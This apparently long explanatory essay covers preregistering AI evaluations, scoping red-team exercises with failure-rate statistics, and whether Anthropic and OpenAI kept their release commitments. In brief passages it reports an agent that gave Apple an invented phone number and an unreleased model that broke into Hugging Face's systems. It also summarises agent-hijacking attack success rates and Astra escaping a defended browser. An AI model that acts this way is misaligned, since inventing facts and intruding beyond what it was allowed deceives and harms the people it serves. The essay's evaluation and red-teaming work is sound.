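A company can follow the same order of events, even though it can't swap its own model for the next one on the market. The evaluators can use older models to settle the tasks, attempts and scoring, then register those choices before the developers finish training the new model. They should also copy two entries from the form that Thomas and colleagues supply. One defines which model counts, so that the head of product can't say after a bad score that the team tested an early version. The other sets how many unusable answers will disqualify a run.

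### Locking the file

Some evaluations can't go on a public register. A published list of hacking tasks, for example, would help both attackers and developers who want to train for the test. The evaluator can instead give an outsider a cryptographic hash of the preregistration file before the test. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing even one letter of the file gives a completely different string. After the test, the evaluator shows the outsider the file. If the outsider computes the same hash from it, the file hasn't been changed.

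Zhang (2026) did this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, a study of whether AI models can work out the laws of imaginary worlds, such as one where a steady push gives a steady speed. Many of the marking criteria were in ordinary language, which is easy to reword after an inconvenient result. So Zhang put the predictions, pass criteria, instructions and marking scripts for each world into one file, computed its hash before generating any results, and tagged that version in the project's public history. An automatic check recalculates the hash whenever anyone changes the project. If Zhang later finds a real flaw, the old file stays in place, and a new version gets its own hash and a note of what changed.

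The method shows that a file hasn't changed since someone else received its hash, but not that the author wrote it before seeing any results. Someone who controls the only copy of a project's history can rewrite that history, so the hash has to go to someone outside the project. A sponsor could also prepare one file with a limit of 40 and another with a limit of 60, send both hashes, and later reveal whichever file suits the score. The outsider should therefore accept only one hash per evaluation and record the date.

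### When the test is a single long run

Many of the most informative AI tests are too long and expensive to run more than a few times, so there may be no statistical test to register. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes the first such test run by the CRUX project, in which an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The team defined success as publication and decided to log every time a person had to step in. After two dry runs, the agent succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000.

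People helped it five times. Four of these followed from Apple's rules or from faults in the set-up, such as a crash that required a restart. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The verdict that the agent almost managed alone therefore depends on how one sorts the five. The team had told the agent beforehand that some help, such as solving the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, would not count against it. But a sceptic could still call the restart a failure, and an enthusiast could blame the lost login on the set-up. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators specify what help they will allow, and how much. For an agent that has to break into a practice network, the plan might say:

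| What the person does | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Restarts crashed software | Allowed, and recorded |
| Solves a puzzle meant to block bots | Allowed, and recorded |
| Reminds the agent of a password it already has | Allowed twice, then the run fails |
| Suggests a way into the network | The run fails |

The list should cover misconduct too. The app-building agent gave Apple an invented phone number, and the team noticed only in a later review. A count of interventions would have missed this because the agent did it without help.

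The project's second test shows why time belongs on the list. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. At the 120-hour deadline, the agents handed in drafts that they rated as weak. The team gave them another 24 hours to see the best they could do. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Since the extra day could only have helped the agents, it doesn't weaken the finding that they failed. If they had succeeded, readers would have had to wonder whether the team would have kept extending the deadline until they did.

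Kirgis and colleagues also asked 12 of their coauthors for forecasts before sharing any results. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of writing a paper that the reviewers would accept, so the rejections surprised few people. But nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and the agents instead debugged their own computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Seven of 11 expected the agents to cherry-pick their results, but the team found no significant sign of it, and the agents dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them. Without the forecasts, anybody could now claim to have expected competent, honest engineers with poor research judgment.

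A forecast can't replace a disconfirmation criterion, however, because it records what a person expects but not what they will believe if they are wrong. The coauthors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions, and no forecast could settle that. The core team's members also doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They say so openly, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future. A team that included such collaborators could add a survey question asking which grade from the reviewers would change the respondent's mind about runaway progress.

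### The case against, and the evidence so far

The economists John Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning, whom Vaccaro quotes, make the most direct objection. They argued in 2023 that preregistration makes sense for expensive experiments but has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone who doubts the result can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a pleasing result, and that rerunning the published version doesn't show what happened in the versions the author discarded. The economists still have a point about public models, since a determined critic could try hundreds of variations, as Vaccaro did. Their argument is much weaker for release decisions, because nobody outside the company can rerun a test on an unreleased model.

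Others worry that people will cheat by exploring freely and then registering whatever worked. The template's questions about pilot runs make this riskier but rely on honest answers. Waiting for a new model is a better safeguard, since there is nothing to explore yet. But a researcher could still register many plans and report only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues point out that one registration site blocks near-identical entries and another eventually makes every entry public.

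Some researchers fear that fixed plans would discourage the accidental discoveries on which the study of AI models has often depended. Vaccaro answers that people may explore as much as they like if they label it as exploration. That is enough for a journal article, but in a release evaluation somebody may stumble on a dangerous ability that no task was meant to test. The sponsor shouldn't be able to ignore it just because it wasn't in the plan. The clause can prevent this by specifying that a score of 50 or below settles only the claim under test.

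Any single registered version can also seem arbitrary when thousands were possible, so researchers can register a range of versions and a rule for combining them, such as taking the average or the worst case. The worst case is often the sensible choice for a safety test, because an attacker will use whichever version works. The limit then has to allow for the number of versions, since the highest of ten noisy scores will usually be above the average.

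Evidence that preregistration works comes mainly from psychology. Vaccaro cites early studies, including a 2021 comparison by Anne Scheel and colleagues, as signs that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more negative results. Scheel's team looked at registered reports, which a journal reviews before any results exist. That early review removes the temptation to reject dull findings, which a dated plan alone does not do, so the comparison may not apply to preregistration alone. Researchers may also choose to preregister their riskier ideas, which would produce more negative results even if preregistering changed no one's behaviour.

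Zhu and Zhang note that language researchers have proposed and debated preregistration but rarely carried it out, so there are few cases to compare. Their own study and Wu's show that a team can follow a registered rule even when the result is disappointing. But both teams chose to commit to a rule and then published what happened, so their studies provide little evidence about how a sponsor who signed reluctantly would act.

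Such a sponsor may depart from the plan without mentioning it. Vaccaro accepts departures if researchers disclose and justify them, but somebody has to compare the report with the plan to find undisclosed ones. The evaluator can make that easy by printing the registered clause, unedited, on the first page of the report, with the score and the sponsor's decision directly below it.

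## How do the answers set the scope of a red-team exercise?

The hacking test has 120 fixed tasks, so its preregistered clause can include a score. A red team makes up its attempts as it goes, and each may depend on how the last one went. The sponsor therefore has to say in advance how hard the team must look and what the sponsor will conclude from the findings.

Suppose an online pharmacy plans to launch a customer-service model that can look up orders and change delivery addresses. The operations director hires a red team to find out whether the model will give one customer's details to another. When the team asks what would change the director's mind, the director says, "If you find a leak, I'll hold the launch. If you find nothing, I'll be reassured." The second sentence is incomplete because it applies equally to two interns who find nothing in an afternoon and six specialists who find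 nothing in three weeks. The director has to say how much effort would be reassuring, including the testers' skills, their access to the model and the time they spend.

One confirmed leak shows that the model can leak, but a clean result shows only that this search didn't find a leak. Drug researchers have the same problem. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

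The asymmetry is weaker when the question is how often the model leaks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two possible failure rates, 1% and 0.5%, in a test of 520 attempts. If no attempt succeeds, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If one succeeds, they still shift that way by a factor of about seven, because a 1% rate would have produced about five successes. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result hardly changes the odds, and a single success is stronger evidence than a clean result. A clean result can therefore be informative for a sponsor who can tolerate an occasional failure, but much less so for one who can't tolerate any.

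### How much does a clean result rule out?

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean attempts, the failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean attempts.

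The number of attempts needed depends partly on how much worse the sponsor considers an unsafe release than a needless delay. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers it 100 times as bad, and who starts out thinking the system is equally likely to have a certain failure rate or half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, the regulator needs 915 attempts without a failure before allowing the release. If it is 0.01%, the regulator needs about 92,000, which is more than most red teams could make.

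### Attempts that are not independent

The formula assumes the attempts are independent, which is rarely true in red teaming. Suppose the pharmacy's team makes 300 attempts by writing ten variations on each of 30 ideas. If the model resists one variation, it will probably resist the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations per idea and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 300 attempts to the equivalent of about 158, which raises the bound from 1% to roughly 1.9%. If all ten variations always gave the same result, the 300 attempts would be equivalent to 30, and the bound would be about 10%.

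A skilled tester also learns from each refusal, so each attempt depends on earlier ones. Kaur therefore counts such a tester's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 messages. If six testers work separately and all fail, that makes six trials, too few for the 3/*n* shortcut. The exact calculation gives an upper bound of 39% on the chance of success, so the next tester of the same skill could still have a substantial chance of succeeding.

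Real attackers also adapt. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, measured how much difference adapting makes. The strongest existing method of turning an AI agent against its user worked 11% of the time on a model released in October 2024. The best new method that red-teamers designed for that model worked 81% of the time. If the model had resisted all the old methods, that would have been little evidence that it could resist the new ones.

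CAISI also repeated attempts at five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had the same independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, and the average would have been close to 100%. It reached only 80% because some tasks were much harder than others, so repeating an attempt was no substitute for trying a different task.

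### What would persuade the red team?

The evaluator should also ask the testers, "What would persuade you that the safeguard is sound?" A tester may reply that nothing would, because every model breaks eventually. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* offers some evidence for this. It describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. But the models' failure rates differed sharply, and a tester who calls them all unsound would ignore that difference.

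It helps to ask whom the safeguard should stop, and for how long. The tester might then say, "If I failed after five days with a customer's access, I'd accept that the safeguard would stop most people. But you'd have to show me that I would have found a weakness if there was one."

Kaur recommends a positive control for this purpose, like the deliberately trained model in the scheming case. The pharmacy's engineers could plant a weakness in a second copy of the model and give each tester both copies without saying which is which.

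As with the hacking test, the evaluator also needs to know the false-alarm rate. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign would break 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because the testers have access that no customer could get, a clean result cuts the odds only to two-thirds. Five clean results from this second kind of campaign would lower the odds less than one from the first.

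Even testers who find the planted weakness may miss a natural one, which can be harder to spot.

### A one-page scope

The answers give the team enough to write the scope. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's AI red team recommends starting with the possible harm and working backwards to how it might happen. The same model can do far more damage summarising patients' records than helping with creative writing, so the use matters as much as the model. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, and the pharmacy should do the same.

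The scope for the pharmacy might read:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are we testing? | The launch version, with every safeguard on and with invented customer accounts |
| What harm concerns us? | Somebody learns where another customer lives or which medicines they take |
| Who might cause it? | A stranger, a former partner, or a customer who makes an honest mistake |
| What counts as a failure? | **Severe:** the model reveals an address or a medicine, or redirects a delivery. **Moderate:** it confirms that a named person is a customer. Two people who did not make the attempt judge each case. |
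| How hard will the team look? | 600 separate conversations, with at most ten variations on any idea. Six experienced testers also work alone for five days each, with a customer's access and the model's written instructions. |
| How do we check the search? | At least five of the six testers must find the planted weakness in the altered copy, on which they spend another five days. |
| What would delay the launch? | One severe failure that the account records confirm, or moderate failures in more than six of the 600 conversations |
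| What would a clean result permit? | A launch to 5% of customers for eight weeks, with staff checking every address change. A full launch needs a second decision. |
| Who decides? | The data protection officer. Only the chief executive can overrule them, in writing. |
| What is out of scope, and why? | Medical advice, because pharmacists are testing it separately. Rudeness, because customer surveys will reveal it and the company can correct it after launch. |
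| What about surprises? | 60 hours of open exploration, which the team reports separately |

The pharmacy's call centre records about ten attempts a month to obtain somebody else's details. If all 600 conversations are clean and independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.5%, or at most about one success every 20 months. If the attempts are as correlated as before, the bound is closer to one every ten months. The director may accept that rate for confirming a name but not for a home address, and should say so before the team starts. The six campaigns put a much looser bound on what a determined expert could do, so a clean result permits only a limited launch.

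The delay rule needs levels of severity because a rule triggered by "any failure at all" would have stopped all 13 models in the competition, and a sponsor who signed it would probably have to break it. An average across all failures doesn't work either, because CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, and a rare success at theft matters more than frequent success at sending the email. The check against the account records is needed because language models sometimes invent details, and a made-up address, though a fault, doesn't reveal where a customer lives.

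As with the hacking tasks, the scope also has to specify how the team counts attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that red-teamers often compare success rates that measure different things, which they liken to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. A definition can also be precise but useless, as in their example of counting a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus".

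Kaur found a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. The company tested 328 harmful requests and counted four that produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it collected five responses to each request, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate how many requests were risky, but not how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

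### The assumptions behind a clean result

Even a thorough search supports a wider claim only with some further assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require AI developers to list and defend these assumptions. For tests of an existing model, it identifies three: that the evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous tasks they stand for, and that the evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. If developers can't justify these assumptions, the paper argues, nobody should infer anything about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

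Kaur makes the same point with probabilities. Suppose the pharmacy's model leaks only when someone writes in Polish, and the team's 600 conversations are all in English. All 600 could be free of leaks even if the model leaked to everyone who wrote in Polish. To apply the 0.5% bound to real customers, the director has to assume that the test conversations resemble what those customers will write.

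Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators stop development if the assumptions are inadequately justified, even when the tests find nothing. They are writing about catastrophic risks, and they think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about people misusing AI, but not yet those about AI systems acting on their own. Applied strictly, their rule could block almost any system, since nobody can prove that they have thought of every danger. Such a strict standard may be appropriate for a model that could help build a weapon, but it is too strict for a pharmacy's chatbot.

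The pharmacy can still write down each assumption with an event that would show it to be false. For example, "Customers can reach the model only through the website" will become false when the company connects the model to the telephone line. The clean result will then no longer cover the whole service, and the team will have to test the new route. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators state when their findings will become obsolete, such as after developers retrain the model or put it to a new use.

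### "Security theater"

A careful scope is of little use if no finding can affect the launch. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led developers to withhold the model. Follow-up was often vague, and outsiders could rarely tell whether developers had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning a display of security that provides little protection.

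Their evidence on release decisions is weaker than it first appears, because they found the six cases through published reports and news stories, and a company that abandoned a model after a bad result would have had little reason to publicise it. The exercises were still useful, since in every case they revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Fixing a fault before release is also a legitimate response, but without a criterion stated in advance, an outsider can't tell a company that fixed everything serious from one that would have released the model whatever happened.

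Feffer and colleagues also warn that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while external teams may recommend it but usually can't enforce it. In the pharmacy's scope, the red team reports to a data protection officer who can delay the launch and has no sales target. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for red teams includes what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for fixing what the team finds. The sponsor's answer to "What would change your mind?" also covers what happens to the launch while those fixes are made.

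Official guidance has since moved in this direction. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, advises developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, preferably along with the attackers they have in mind and their assumptions. Developers should then gather evidence, plan regular retests and decide whether all this is sufficient, ideally with outside review. In May 2025 UK AISI showed how a developer could express red-team results as the effort someone would need to evade the safeguards, and use that figure to estimate how much real misuse the safeguards would prevent. A result such as "six experts each spent five days trying and failed" is easier to use in this estimate than "we found no serious problems".

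*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes companies naming dangerous capabilities in advance. It recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who build it, and making clear who decides how to respond to the results. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) adds that some developers have begun using safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk. The next section examines whether companies acted on the limits they set.

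Published reports have often left out what readers need to judge a clean result. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025. Twelve acknowledged their assumptions, but the average score for describing the testers' access and resources was only 0.35 out of 2. Nearly all of the reports came out before UK AISI's guidance, so they can't show whether it worked. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and attempts. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how closely related the attempts were.

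### Leaving room for surprises

A detailed scope could stop testers from noticing problems it doesn't list. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly criticize safety benchmarks for measuring only kinds of harm that people already know about. Testers can look further, as Microsoft's team did when a new model seemed unusually persuasive and they explored how criminals might use it for scams. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming itself focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. At the pharmacy, a leak might begin with an employee who trusts the model's summary of a call and posts a parcel to the wrong person.

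Feffer and colleagues found that vague instructions avoid steering testers towards particular problems but can make the exercise less relevant to real use. In one case, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. If the pharmacy left its whole exercise open-ended, the team might spend three weeks collecting rude replies.

The 60 hours of exploration are therefore separate from the fixed tests, and the team should schedule them so that overruns don't use them up. The explorers may look at anything, including matters the scope excludes, and they record roughly how they spend their time. Their findings need a separate part of the report. A confirmed leak is real however they found it, but explorers follow whatever looks promising, so their success rate doesn't estimate the model's failure rate. Finding nothing in 60 hours doesn't support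 a 3/*n* bound either.

Suppose the explorers notice that the model's delivery reminders name the medicine and appear on the locked screen of a phone the whole family shares. No attacker is involved, and none of the 600 conversations would have exposed the problem. Under the scope, this is a severe failure because the model has revealed a medicine to someone else. The data protection officer has to delay the launch, even if the model passed every fixed test.

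## Have AI developers kept to the release criteria they set in advance?

The pharmacy's criteria cover one launch of one chatbot. The largest AI developers have made similar promises about all their future models, in documents called safety frameworks. In these, a company answers "What would change your mind?" by naming the abilities that would make it add safeguards, delay a release or stop training. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Models have since reached some of the limits in both. Each company has made some sacrifices to follow its criteria, but Anthropic has withdrawn its most demanding promise and OpenAI has begun rewriting its framework.

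### From a promise to a test score

Anthropic (2026) described its original promises as "if-then commitments" when it announced the third version of its policy. If a model passes a stated level of ability, the company brings in stricter safeguards. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.

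The "if" in a release criterion is usually too broad to test directly. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that can "significantly help" people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers turn such a threshold into tests. They first compare the new model with an older one they consider safe, and if the new model does worse on biology benchmarks, they can usually stop there. Otherwise they ask experts what holds novices back, such as a lack of laboratory skills, and test whether the model can make up for it. If nothing obvious still holds novices back, they have novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

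The frameworks mostly don't specify which score counts, so somebody has to decide at every stage. The first version of Anthropic's framework relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that each model is far enough from the thresholds. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, OpenAI's framework doesn't describe its tests in detail either.

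The missing number mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic was deciding whether its model Mythos 5.2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of one exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no participant's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model fell short of the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have reversed the decision.

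Anthropic has a good reason to leave scores out of a policy that has to last for years, but that reason doesn't apply to the plan for a single evaluation. The week before this exercise, the company could have written down that 20 working days and a feasibility score of 6 would persuade it, then chosen new figures for the next model.

### Honest revision and moving the goalposts

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Some revision is healthy, since a company that never changed its framework would be judging today's models by guesses made in 2023. But a limit that the company can rewrite after seeing the score isn't a limit. Three questions help to tell the difference:

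1. **Was the reason available before the result?** It counts in the company's favour if it had already given the reason, or if the reason is a fact that nobody could have known earlier. It counts against the company if anyone could have given the reason years ago, but the company first mentioned it when the limit was about to apply.
2. **Does the company still report the result under the old criterion?** Readers can then judge the change for themselves.
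3. **Would it have made the same change if the result had gone the other way?** This is the question from the capital punishment study, applied to a rule instead of an objection. A head of product who raises the hacking limit from 50 to 60 because ten tasks were too easy should have been equally willing to lower it to 40 if ten were too hard.

Outsiders can only guess at the answer to the third question, but a company's record of revising its rules can inform the guess. If every revision loosens the rules, the answer is probably no.

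Anthropic fell short of its own rules in several minor ways in 2024, according to its record of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had also promised a safety margin, so that its tests would give warning before a model six times larger in effective scale became dangerous, but it hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish that margin. Its new policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

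Both changes look bad because they loosened rules that Anthropic had just broken. But Anthropic reported the breaches itself, and it said it extended the deadline because short ones led to rushed tests. A team that had met the deadline by rushing a test could have made the same complaint. The margin was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic promised it and then found that nobody could measure it reliably. Trying the method before making the promise might have revealed this.

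### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to pause, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic did act on the lower levels of this policy. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and it reports that it applied the relevant safeguards when a model came close to a threshold and it was unclear whether the model had crossed it. The main example was biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. The company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but, as Righetti argued of such tests, passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies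 finish.

Anthropic also did more than its criterion required in February 2026. It had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it was guarding against a model with harmful aims of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because it found crossing the threshold increasingly hard to rule out and considered its assessments too subjective to rely on alone.

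Another change is harder to defend. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protecting models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. That may well be right, and Anthropic recorded the change openly, but it could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard in 2024 and did so only when it was about to be bound by it.

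The higher levels were a bigger problem. Anthropic had left most of them undefined, and it came to believe that it might be unable to meet them alone. It cited a RAND report that called the strongest security standard for protecting models "currently not possible". It also complained that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that governments had become more interested in competition than in safety. It argued that pausing while less careful companies carried on might make the world less safe. It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

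In February 2026, before any model had forced it to pause, the company replaced the promise. It now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development if necessary in two situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
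| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |

Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless competitor. This is arguably the most likely situation, and the one in which a pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but the head of product could say the same about a bad hacking score and still release the system.

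The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The defender had argued for the change for about a year, so it wasn't an excuse invented for a particular release. But they also accepted that the policy had been easy to read as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and considered the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one a massive change.

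Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thought that the company had given up its hard commitments, but preferred an open break to a silent one or a change made just before a release. This seems fair, since Anthropic gave its reasons before it had a bad result to explain away, and some of them, such as the slow pace of regulation, were easier to see in 2026 than in 2023. The revision looks honest by most of the test, but it removed the company's answer to "What would change your mind?" in the case where outsiders most needed one. Mowshowitz's follow-up described the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

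### A threshold that is hard to define

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The same threshold determines when the company must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. Its wording therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic's list of changes shows how often the company has altered it:

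| Version | What counts |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own triggers stricter safeguards |
| October 2024 | That ability only prompts more testing, but a new threshold covers models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | The new threshold becomes two: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
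| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in what AI systems can do, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A steady or slowing pace of progress doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

The April clarification makes a large difference because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, which is a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, increasing scale 81-fold (9 × 9). Researchers who get twice as much done won't necessarily double the rate of progress, since they may still have to wait for computers or for experiments to finish.

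The July change also excludes the case where AI tools double the speed of research while new ideas become twice as hard to find. Progress continues at its old pace, so the model hasn't crossed the threshold, even though removing the tools would halve that pace. Anthropic excludes this case because the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend may stay steady. A model can also cross the threshold by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

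AI developers have not agreed on where to set such a limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its most serious level of self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The second criterion is a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic looks for a doubling.

The wording became important in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz thought the company could not be confident of that after METR's report, although the estimate concerned a newer internal model. The July wording requires the overall pace of progress to double. A factor of 1.9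 looks very close to that, but if it measures how much slower research would be without AI, Anthropic can reply that it is a different measure from the one in the July wording.

Anthropic made the July change months before METR's estimate, so the estimate can't have prompted it. Anthropic was also open about the change, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the new threshold. But it had already admitted in February that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out, and the July version removed one way of crossing it. Outsiders can't know whether Anthropic would have been as quick to fix an ambiguity that made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic could answer much of the suspicion by reporting how each new model does under both the February wording and the current one.

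### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is at that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Critics had pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't yet specified any such safeguards.

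OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls and increased its monitoring of the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

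Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold, although some Astra training continued. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. It also announced that the safeguards were now good enough for release and that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

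OpenAI was cautious in deciding that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra used two previously unknown flaws during that test. With experts directing the assessment, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system. OpenAI could have argued against the Critical label on the grounds that these weren't "many" systems, but it accepted the label. It had begun restricting work on the model more than three weeks earlier, when the label was only a possibility.

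It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development". Read literally, the promise required it to stop all work on Astra until it had finished defining the new standard, and it was still defining that standard in the weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI followed a looser reading, under which any work that already met strict enough controls could continue. The criterion still had some effect, since OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays".

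The criterion also doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI dates the two-week pause from that incident. OpenAI might have stopped some training even if Astra had done badly on every test.

The standard for ending the delay was vaguer than the one for starting it. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reported that, in tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Other protections may catch many of the remaining 8.5%, and the company limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. But OpenAI's announcement didn't include aminimum refusal rate for release, so outsiders can't tell whether 85% would also have been enough.

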